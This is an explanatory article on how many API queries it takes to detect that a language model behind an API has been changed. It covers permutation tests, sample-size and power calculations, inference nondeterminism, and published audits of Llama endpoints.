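# How many queries it takes to detect that a language model API has changed: sample sizes, prompt choice and cost

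## What a model equality test compares and what its budget is spent on

A model equality test is a statistical test of whether two sources of text produce replies with the same probabilities when given the same prompts and settings. It is mainly used on language model APIs, which are paid services that reply to prompts sent by a program. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) named the problem and stated it formally in *Model Equality Testing*.

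A customer of a language model API sees little besides the replies. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) on its own machines and can change them while the model name in the customer's request stays the same. It might quantize the model, which means storing the weights at lower precision, say 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16 or 32, to save memory and computing time. It might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. It might add a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets the provider recognise the text later. It might also edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text) or send the request to another model.

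The obvious reason for a provider to change the model behind an API is to save money. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also cites pressure to start replying quickly, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites fixes for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Other changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Such changes matter to developers whose software depends on the replies, researchers who want to reproduce an experiment, and regulators who assume that the API still serves the model they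 assessed.

### A change behind a constant name

On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a newer model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters, judging by their names. Programs that requested the old model by name received no error message.

Together AI publicly listed the redirect in its *Changelog* (2026), describing it as one of several "same-lineage upgrades with compatible behavior". Under the policy in its *Deprecations*, customers get three days' notice of such a redirect and can keep the old version by renting a dedicated endpoint, a server reserved for them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, whose monitoring detected the switch from the outside, call the new model "entirely different". A provider may reasonably regard a successor as compatible even when the change disrupts a researcher's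 unfinished series of measurements. On February 25, less than four weeks after the switch, Together AI withdrew the replacement too.

Cloudflare (2026) also announced that from May 30 it would serve requests for Kimi K2.5 with Kimi K2.6, at a higher price. Announced switches are useful to anyone who builds detectors, because the change and its date are known. They are little help in estimating how often unannounced switches happen. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of the 53 endpoints they watched for 23 days, and a public changelog directly corroborated one of the eight.

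### Why one reply proves nothing

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (128,256 of them for Llama 3). At each step the model computes a score zᵢ, the logit, for every token i in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature T controls how random the draw is:

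P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, unless another token is tied with it.

These token-by-token draws give every possible reply to a prompt some probability. The full set of those probabilities is the model's output distribution for that prompt at those settings. An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, so two different replies don't show that the model has changed. A change to the model alters the distribution, which an auditor can observe only through samples.

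Comparing the whole distribution also catches changes that simpler checks miss. The usual check is a benchmark score, mostly based on short answers decoded at or near temperature zero. Gao and colleagues point out that greedy decoding only tests whether the most likely next token has stayed the same. Asking the model for its name is a worse check, because Zhu and colleagues note that such questions don't detect differences in size, version or quantization.

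### The formal test

The auditor first fixes a prompt distribution π, in practice a list of m prompts with equal weight, chosen to represent some task. The reference distribution P describes the replies of the model as it should be. The API distribution Q describes what the endpoint returns now. Both use the same settings, including the temperature and the maximum reply length of L tokens. The auditor draws a reference sample from P and a detection sample from Q, with n replies per prompt, so that the API supplies N = m × n completions in all. The null hypothesis is

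H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in π and every reply y,

and the alternative is that the two differ somewhere.

The test can report a change when there is none, or it can miss a real one. The auditor caps the probability of a false report at a chosen level α, the false-alarm rate, commonly 0.05 or 0.01. Power is the probability of detecting a real change. Among tests within that cap, the auditor wants the one with the most power for the fewest paid replies.

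A test's power depends on the change to be detected and the query budget. Gao and colleagues ran one test on open-weight models from 2024 with m = 25, N = 250 and α = 0.05. It detected 4-bit quantization of Llama-3.1 8B essentially every time, but flagged 8-bit quantization of the same model in only 8% of trials, barely above the 5% expected by chance. When they compared unaltered models with themselves, the false alarm rate was 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%.

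To compare P and Q, the auditor reduces a sample from each to one number, the test statistic, which grows as the samples become less alike. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from the average similarity of replies within and between the samples. Counting how often each reply occurs would be impractical, because 25 prompts and 50-token replies give more than 10²⁵⁶ possible prompt-reply pairs, and the same reply may never appear twice in a small sample.

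### From a statistic to a p-value

The permutation procedure determines how large the statistic must be to count as evidence of a change, without relying on any theory of how language models behave. If H₀ is true, the labels "reference" and "API" carry no information, so the replies can be relabeled at random. The auditor pools all the replies, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below α, the auditor reports a change.

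For example, a prompt might ask for a colour in a single word, with "blue" and "green" as the only replies. The reference sample is blue, blue, blue, green, and the API returns green, blue, green, green. The test statistic is the difference between the two samples' shares of "blue", which is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. There are 70 ways to split the eight replies into two samples of four, and 34 of them give a difference of at least 0.5 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 34/70, or about 0.49, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

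More samples with the same proportions change the verdict:

| Replies on each side | "Blue" in reference | "Blue" from API | p-value |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 0.012 |

The test also needs a minimum number of replies. With three on each side, even the most extreme outcome, all blue against all green, has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10. The test can therefore never reach significance at α = 0.05, and the money spent on it is wasted.

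An auditor who can draw unlimited samples from P can instead compare fresh reference samples with each other many times to see how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues did this for most of their experiments. The permutation procedure needs no extra samples but may have less power.

A p-value above α does not show that the model is unchanged, since the budget may have been too small to detect the change. The result also applies only to the prompts in π. A rejection does not identify the cause, because a new system prompt, new weights or a new type of graphics card can each change Q. The change may also affect only some requests. Zhu and colleagues model a provider who sends a fraction q of requests to a substitute model, which makes Q a mixture of the true model and the substitute. This is hard to detect when q is small.

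### Auditing once and monitoring over time

The same test can be used for a one-off audit or for monitoring. In an audit, P comes from trusted weights, such as those a developer has published, and the test checks whether the API serves that model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. In monitoring, P comes from the same endpoint at an earlier date, and the test checks whether anything has changed since. Monitoring works for closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot obtain. It cannot detect problems that were already present at the start, so an endpoint quantized from its first day will pass every later check.

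For an audit, the auditor buys one detection sample from the API and produces the reference sample on their own or rented hardware. For monitoring, both samples come from the API, with the reference sample bought once and a new detection sample bought at every check. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used 5 prompts, with 50 completions per prompt for the reference sample (250 in total) and 3 per prompt for each check (15 in total). A year of hourly checks would take 131,400 completions. They estimate that the initial stage, including the search for suitable prompts, costs $0.0045 per endpoint and that a year of hourly checks costs $0.52, more than a hundred times as much.

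So in monitoring it is better to collect a large reference sample and keep the detection sample small. With a large reference sample, a few new replies can be enough to reach significance. In the colour example, three replies against three could never reach significance, but three green replies against a reference of fifty blue ones give a p-value of 1 in 23,426. The reference sample should also be large from the start because nobody can draw more samples from the old model once the endpoint has changed.

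A test with α = 0.05, run every hour on an endpoint that never changes, will raise about 438 false alarms a year. The auditor has to choose α and the frequency of checks together, or use a method designed for repeated testing, such as e-values, a measure of evidence that can accumulate from check to check.

### Three levels of access

How much each request reveals depends on what the auditor can see.

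- **Text only.** The API returns the reply and nothing more. Every provider offers this, and a test that needs nothing else works everywhere, but each reply is only a single draw from the distribution.
- **Text with log probabilities.** Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. One such reply shows part of the distribution directly. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return between 5 and 20 of these values. Auditors have to check provider by provider; *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists documentation pages for eleven.
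- **Text with a local copy of the claimed model.** This is possible only for models with published weights. The local copy can supply any number of reference replies, and it can also score each API reply by how probable the true model finds it. Zhu and colleagues use it in both ways, and their test needs just one paid reply per prompt, which it ranks among many local ones.

An auditor who has a local copy of a model doesn't have to use everything it provides. Gao and colleagues had the weights of the Llama models but used only the text the models generated.

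### What the auditor chooses

Within a given level of access, the auditor sets the number of prompts m, the number of samples per prompt n, the reply length, the temperature, α, and, in monitoring, the frequency of checks. Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output, so a check costs N times the price of one prompt and one reply. Published designs spend that money in very different ways:

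| | Gao and colleagues | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Access | Text | Log probabilities | Text |
| Prompts, m | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| Samples per prompt, n | 10 on average | 10 | 3 |
| API completions per check, N | 250 | 10 | 15 |
| Reply length | 50 tokens | 1 token | 1 token |
| Temperature | 1 | Not relevant | 0, or the lowest on offer |

The first design uses up to 12,500 output tokens per check, and the third uses 15. The third needs so few because it uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more first tokens are nearly tied, so a slight change in the weights visibly shifts the replies. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt would return the same token before and after most small changes, so 15 single-token completions would not detect them.

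## Deciding which change must be caught and measuring the endpoint's ordinary noise

The number of replies an auditor needs depends on α, the desired power and the smallest change the test must catch. Whatever the budget, some changes will be too small to detect reliably, because the power of a test falls towards α as Q approaches P. A claim of "80% power" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change it refers to.

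Naming the type of change is not enough either, because detection rates vary widely between models. The test caught 8-bit quantization of Llama-3.1 8B in only 8% of trials, but Gao and colleagues used it to detect the same change in every trial for Llama-3 70B, in 79% for Llama-3 8B, in 30% for Mistral 7B and in 6% for Gemma-2 9B, which is about the false-alarm rate. Although these are 2024 models, an auditor of any model has to specify the change, the model and the prompts together.

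The auditor also has to decide what counts as no change. Read literally, H₀ allows no difference between P and Q, so a strict test with enough replies will eventually detect differences that nobody cares about. Gao and colleagues used 32-bit weights (fp32) as their reference, and with enough replies several tests could perfectly distinguish these from the same weights stored in 16 bits (fp16), a change few customers would call a substitution.

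### A graded scale of small changes

Chauvin and colleagues created the TinyChange benchmark to measure how small a change a detector can find. It makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model using five kinds of change, each of which doubles in size from one copy to the next.

| Change | Smallest | Largest | Copies |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
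| Removing the smallest weights | 1 in 1,024 | all | 11 |
| Removing random weights | 1 in 1,024 | all | 11 |
| Adding Gaussian noise to every weight | standard deviation 0.00003 | standard deviation 1 | 16 |

Each fine-tuning step updates the model on a single real conversation between a user and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose these conversations because they resemble what the models already write, so training on them changes the output only subtly. They applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered copies.

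LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains only two small matrices per layer, whose product it adds to them. Every detector that Chauvin and colleagues tried had more trouble with LoRA than with the same number of steps of full fine-tuning. To explain this, they measured how far each method had moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences):

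| Steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full ÷ LoRA |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA change the model about as much as one step of full fine-tuning.

Their explanation is geometric. Let A be the matrix of changes that full fine-tuning makes to a layer, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly A acts in each of its main directions. The size of A is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). LoRA of rank k can act in only k directions (TinyChange uses k = 8), and the best approximation to A within that limit has size √(σ₁² + … + σₖ²), which is never larger than the size of A. If LoRA comes close to this best approximation, as the argument assumes, its update should be smaller, but this doesn't explain why it is 3,000 times smaller. Some of the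 gap may arise because TinyChange applies LoRA only to the attention layers and uses the same learning rate for both methods. A provider who wanted LoRA to alter a model's behaviour would probably train it harder than TinyChange does.

TinyChange contains no quantized or watermarked models and no edited system prompts. For quantization and watermarks, auditors can use Gao and colleagues' public dataset of about a million replies, some from 8-bit, 4-bit and watermarked versions of five models.

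### Why identical requests get different replies

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, an unchanged endpoint can reply differently to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

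Identical requests can get different results mainly because the server processes them in batches of different sizes. It handles many customers' requests together, and its kernels (the programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics card, or GPU) divide up their sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the customer can neither see nor control. Another common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish in a different order each time. He shows that this is not the main cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

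He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. But these kernels are slower, which gives providers a reason not to use them. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds with them instead of 26.

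*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs also alter replies, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Successive requests to an API may well reach different GPUs. Some models also route each token through a few of their many specialised sub-networks, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch.

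This noise matters little at temperature 1, where the random draw of tokens far outweighs it, but at temperature zero it determines whether two replies match. The most common reply in the Feynman experiment made up only 7.8% of the total, so checking whether two replies were identical would raise a false alarm more than nine times out of ten. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared API replies with locally generated ones for 100 prompts at temperature zero, using Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and never found an exact match. Log probabilities vary even when the text doesn't. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the log probability of each token fluctuated around its average.

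### Testing the unchanged endpoint against itself

Noise is harmless to a two-sample test if both samples contain the same noise, because it is then part of both P and Q. It causes false alarms when the conditions differ, for instance if the auditor collects the reference sample on a quiet night and the detection sample on a busy afternoon. The permutation procedure does not correct for this, because it treats all replies as interchangeable when the model is unchanged. Replies that shared a batch or a GPU may resemble each other more than replies from another day.

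To avoid this, the auditor can compare many pairs of samples from the unchanged endpoint before setting a threshold, using the same m and n as the planned test, to see how large the statistic gets from noise alone. With 1,000 comparisons and α = 0.01, the threshold is about the tenth-largest value. A hundred comparisons are too few for such a low α, because even if none raises a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

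Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 such comparisons for each of five models. They mixed the 16 test prompts with 48 random ones, as a busy server would, to make the noise realistic.

On a live endpoint, the model may change unnoticed during the self-test, so Chauvin and colleagues judged each endpoint against its own history. They compared each day's hourly replies with the previous day's and reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. This rule adapts to noisy endpoints, but the figure of 12 is a judgement and does not correspond to a known α.

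The comparisons should span different hours and days. Randomly splitting one day's replies gives both halves the same mix of conditions, which hides any day-to-day variation.

The prompt can also change without the auditor noticing. Before a chat model sees a message, software wraps it in a chat template, which is text that marks who is speaking. Gao and colleagues checked their templates by comparing their own prompt token counts with those each API reported. For Llama-3.1 the counts differed, because the standard template inserts the current date and the APIs at that time left it out. They switched to the Llama-3 template, which matched. By October 2024, Together AI had started including the date, so an auditor still using the old template could have mistaken a change in the prompt for a change in the model. A template with a date also makes the prompt slightly different every day.

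### When honest deployments differ

An audit against published weights also has the problem that the provider's hardware and software will rarely match the auditor's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* questions text-only tests for this reason and because of their low power. It applied Gao and colleagues' test to quantized models, with 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token replies and α = 0.05. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test worked better on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but its power still fell to about 5% when only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version.

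The finding on small models fits some of Gao and colleagues' results, such as the 6% for Gemma-2 9B, but not the 79% for Llama-3 8B. Model size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether quantization will be detectable.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also says that the measured distance between two honest deployments of the same model can be "quite large", even with a reputable provider such as Together AI, and concludes that the test "cannot be fully trusted". It gives no figure and cites Gao and colleagues, but every Together AI endpoint passed their audit. Together AI is therefore a poor example, though other work supports the general concern.

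Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how much honest deployments differ. Their method requires more access than a text-only test, because a verifier with a trusted copy of the model must use the provider's random seed and check whether that copy would have picked the same tokens. They ran three models on different GPUs and with both vLLM and Hugging Face software. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face version had the correct weights and settings but differed from the reference about as much as a version whose cached intermediate results were deliberately reduced to 8 bits each.

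Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether such a difference is acceptable. In their main analysis, they excluded the Hugging Face runs and set the threshold from a pool of vLLM runs on two types of GPU. With this wider pool, their standard score could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, although it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. As a simpler alternative to pooling, they suggest making a small change to the reference, such as using the 8-bit cache, and treating any difference no larger than the one this causes as noise.

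*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) defines a false positive more narrowly, as the test rejecting an endpoint that serves the claimed model "under the reference configuration". Error rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable, since rejecting an endpoint that serves the claimed model with unusual settings could count as a false positive under the broader definition but not under this one.

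### Accepting two references in the 2024 audit

Gao and colleagues handled the ambiguity over precision with a composite null hypothesis, which lists several acceptable references. Their audit of Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024 accepted either the 32-bit weights (P₁) or the 16-bit weights (P₂):

H₀: Q = P₁ or Q = P₂

They tested each endpoint against both references and rejected H₀ only if both p-values were below 0.01. If the endpoint serves P₁, the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, because the first p-value will be below 0.01 at most 1% of the time and requiring a low second p-value can only make rejection rarer.

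They tested all four models on 25 Wikipedia prompts, and the two 8-billion-parameter models also on 20 coding problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 20 chat prompts from UltraChat. Each test used an average of 10 replies per prompt. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions rejected H₀. For endpoints tested on three sets of prompts, they lowered the significance level for each set to 0.01/3 to keep the extra tests from adding false alarms.

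Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two of Groq's four and one of Fireworks AI's four. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI, Replicate and Anyscale passed.

Some of these verdicts are much firmer than others. Perplexity's endpoints failed in every repetition on every set of prompts. Amazon's Llama-3 70B endpoint was borderline, with a rejection rate of 32% in one set of results in the appendix and 58% in the final set.

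The stricter rule made the audit less sensitive. The table compares the test's power on the Wikipedia prompts with the 32-bit reference alone at α = 0.05 and with both references at α = 0.01.

| Model | Watermark | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3 8B | 62% → 30% | 30% → 7% | 38% → 9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3 70B | 57% → 7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
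| Llama-3.1 70B | 26% → 3% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

The lower α accounts for part of the loss of power, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the second reference. With the HumanEval prompts and replies of up to 250 tokens, the test regained some of that power and detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B every time.

A pass is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint serves unquantized weights. On Llama-3 8B, the audit would have missed an 8-bit version at least 93% of the time with any of the three sets of prompts. Together AI passed in every case, although it disclosed at the time that it used quantization.

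Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that he did the work in his role at Stanford and that no audited provider saw the results before publication. The code and data are public, so others can check the verdicts.

### Why an AUC of 0.9 is not 90% power

Published comparisons of detectors often report ROC AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Chauvin and colleagues treat an AUC of 0.9 as good detection. But an auditor needs to know the power at one chosen threshold, and the AUC does not determine it because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms.

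Suppose the statistic follows a bell curve, and the change shifts the curve up by d standard deviations without altering its width. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.9 corresponds to d = 1.81. The threshold for α = 0.01 is 2.33 standard deviations above the unchanged average, so the power is 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.81), or about 30%. At α = 0.05 it is about 57%. Reaching 90% power at α = 0.01 would take an AUC of about 0.995.

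With other distributions, the same AUC can correspond to very different levels of power. If one test in ten on the unchanged endpoint gives a higher statistic than any test on the changed endpoint, the AUC can still be 0.9, but the power at α = 0.01 is zero. If nine tests in ten on the changed endpoint give a higher statistic than any test on the unchanged one, and the tenth gives a lower statistic than all of them, the AUC is again 0.9, but the power is 90%.

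A detector's overall score on TinyChange averages its results on copies with all their weights removed and copies with one step of LoRA, so it is a poor guide to the detector's power to detect any one of them. Karvonen and colleagues restrict their AUC to false-alarm rates of up to 1%, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

### Detectable changes and harmful ones

A test of output distributions shows that the replies have changed, not that they have got worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distances between versions of a model with the differences in their HumanEval scores. They found a moderate correlation, with R² = 0.392, which means that distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the score differences. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1 8B:

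| Version | HumanEval score | Tests that rejected H₀ on the HumanEval prompts |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Azure | 72% | 29% |
| Fireworks AI | 68% | 100% |
| 32-bit reference | 67% | 10% |
| Together AI | 66% | 27% |
| 8-bit | 53% | 45% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 52% | 100% |
| 16-bit reference | 39% | 2% |
| Groq | 26% | 98% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 100% |
| 4-bit | 0% | 100% |

Fireworks AI failed every test but solved as many problems as the 32-bit reference. The 16-bit version scored 28 points lower than the reference but almost always passed, because the auditors had defined it as acceptable. Such a large drop from 16-bit storage is surprising, and the scores come from only 20 problems, so small differences between them mean little. The 32-bit reference also failed 10% of its own tests, ten times the intended rate, so an auditor should measure the false alarm rate directly even when there is a proof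 that it stays within the intended limit.

Other evidence suggests that quantization often lowers scores on standard benchmarks only slightly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, an 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 78.2% for the original. The smaller Llama-3-8B had a larger drop on mathematics problems, from 20.4% to 15.2%.

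The distance is still useful for deciding which alarms to investigate first. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B endpoint was as far from the 32-bit weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, and its Llama-3.1 8B endpoint solved almost none of the coding problems.

An auditor who cares mainly about quality can choose the target change by measuring performance on the task. If the model's weights are published, the auditor can make several altered versions, such as 8-bit, 4-bit and fine-tuned ones, and score each on the task. The test must catch the mildest alteration that produces an unacceptable score. The auditor cannot make such versions of a closed model, but can check the test by changing the temperature or the system prompt. If the test misses that change, it needs more replies or better prompts before anyone relies on it when it detects no change.

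## Calculating how many samples a given change requires

The auditor first chooses the change a test must catch. The number of replies needed then depends on how far that change moves the output distribution. The simplest case has one prompt (so m = 1 and N = n) and two possible replies.

### One prompt with two possible replies

In the colour example, let the probability of "blue" be p₀ before the change and p₁ after it. The auditor collects n replies on each side and compares the two shares of "blue". Each share varies by chance around its true value, with variance p(1 − p)/n, so the difference between them has the standard error

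SE = √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n].

With more than a few dozen replies, the difference roughly follows a bell curve. If the model is unchanged, the curve is centred on zero, and the difference lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time. An auditor with α = 0.05 therefore reports a change beyond that threshold. If the model has changed, the curve is centred on p₁ − p₀. For 80% of it to lie beyond the threshold, its centre must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The test therefore has 80% power when p₁ − p₀ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

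n ≈ (z for α/2 + z for power)² × (p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 in this example.

Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385, replies per side. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560.

A stricter test costs less than one might expect. These are the replies per side for the shift from 50% to 60%:

| False-alarm rate α | 80% power | 90% power |
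| :- | :- | :- |
| 0.05 | 385 | 515 |
| 0.01 | 573 | 730 |
| 0.001 | 837 | 1,025 |

Cutting the false alarm rate α by a factor of fifty slightly more than doubles the required sample, whereas halving the shift to be detected quadruples it. For an auditor who checks an endpoint often, lowering α therefore adds fewer queries than targeting a smaller change.

The starting probability also matters. Detecting a five-point shift from 1% to 6% takes about 210 replies per side instead of 1,560, because the share of a rare reply varies less from sample to sample. The bell curve is a poor approximation when the expected number of "blue" replies is this low (about two in the reference sample), so the auditor should check such a figure with an exact calculation or a simulation.

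### How the reference sample affects the API's share

The formula has one variance term for each side. If the auditor knows p₀ exactly, for instance by reading it from a local copy of the model, the reference term disappears and the API has to supply only 189 replies instead of 385. An auditor without a local copy can approach this figure with a large reference sample. If the reference sample has n_ref replies, the requirement becomes

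(p₁ − p₀)² = (z for α/2 + z for power)² × [p₀(1 − p₀)/n_ref + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

For the shift from 50% to 60% at α = 0.05 and 80% power:

| Reference replies | API replies needed per check |
| :- | :- |
| 196 or fewer | no number is enough |
| 200 | about 10,000 |
| 250 | 876 |
| 385 | 385 |
| 1,000 | 235 |
| 10,000 | 193 |
| p₀ known exactly | 189 |

If the reference sample has 196 or fewer replies, the uncertainty about the old model alone is too large for any amount of new data to make up for. Most of the benefit comes from the first thousand replies.

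### Measuring a change when many replies are possible

With more than two possible replies, a single shift in one probability no longer describes the change. The usual measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

d_TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

If a model gives four replies with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a change turns these into 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, the distance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 5 + 5) = 10 points, or 0.10. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no reply in common. With two possible replies, it is the change in either reply's probability. With several equally weighted prompts, it is the average of the prompts' individual distances.

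*A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) explains that the total variation distance also equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any one set of replies. In the example, that set contains only the first reply, whose probability falls from 40% to 30%. An auditor who knew the right set in advance could count how many of each side's replies fall into it, which reduces the problem to the case of two possible replies. Detecting a distance of 0.10 would then never take more than about 390 replies per side, however many different replies were possible. Any further replies are needed only because the auditor doesn't know where the change lies.

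### Why half the effect takes four times the samples

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of replies. To detect a shift half as large, the auditor has to halve the standard error, which takes four times as many replies. This inverse-square law also holds for more elaborate tests. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of it for their rank-based test, which ranks the API's replies among local ones and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. For small changes, the number of replies the test needs is inversely proportional to a squared measure of how uneven the ranks are.

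Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use the law in reverse, shrinking the change in the model's weights in proportion to 1/√n as n grows. The power of the best possible test then approaches a fixed value. If the change shrank faster, power would fall to α, and if it shrank more slowly, power would rise to 100%.

### What theory guarantees in the worst case

Computer scientists have worked out how many samples an auditor needs without any knowledge of where the change lies. In the standard version of the problem, there are K possible replies, and the test must decide whether P and Q are equal or at least a distance ε apart, with at most a one-in-three chance of error either way. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the best possible test needs a number of samples per side proportional to

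max(K^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), K^(1/2) / ε²).

If the auditor knows P exactly, K^(1/2)/ε² is enough. Both results leave out a constant factor, so they show how N grows but do not give its value. (Chan and colleagues define ε as twice the total variation distance, which only alters the constant.)

Their test shows where the dependence on K comes from. If a reply y occurs X times in the reference sample and Y times in the API sample, it contributes

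((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

to the test statistic. A reply that occurs only once in the two samples together contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0. One that occurs twice on the same side adds 1, and one that occurs once on each side subtracts 1. The test therefore learns only from repeated replies. If all K replies are equally likely, repeats start to appear after roughly √K draws, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

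The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. When N is smaller than K, a change of size ε raises the expected statistic by at least an amount proportional to N²ε²/K, while chance moves it by about √N, so the signal exceeds the noise once N passes K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). When N is larger than K, the signal grows in proportion to Nε² and the noise stays near √K, so the threshold is K^(1/2)/ε². The required N follows the inverse-square law only in this second case, and in the first, halving ε multiplies it by about 2.5.

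For a single token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, with ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 55,000 samples per side before multiplying by the unknown constant. For a 50-token reply, K is about 10²⁵⁵ and the formula gives more than 10¹⁷¹. Even if the reference distribution is known exactly, the number of samples needed is about 10¹³⁰.

### Why the worst case is far from a language model

Gao and colleagues nevertheless detected 4-bit quantization of Llama-3.1 8B essentially every time with 250 replies of 50 tokens. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees success against every possible pair of distributions, including pairs designed to defeat the test.

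Canonne's survey describes such a pair. P and Q assign the same probabilities to about K^(2/3) fairly common replies and differ only on a much larger number of very rare ones, each of which only one of them ever gives. In a sample of ordinary size, almost all the replies that occur more than once are common ones, which are equally likely under P and Q. There is no reason to expect quantization to produce this pattern, because it disturbs the same calculations at every token and so shifts common and rare replies alike.

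The formula also treats replies as unrelated labels, so two 50-token replies that differ in one word count as no more alike than two with no words in common. A test that measures the similarity of replies can detect some changes even from samples in which no reply occurs twice. The theorem still applies, because some changes leave the average similarity the same, but common changes such as quantization often alter it.

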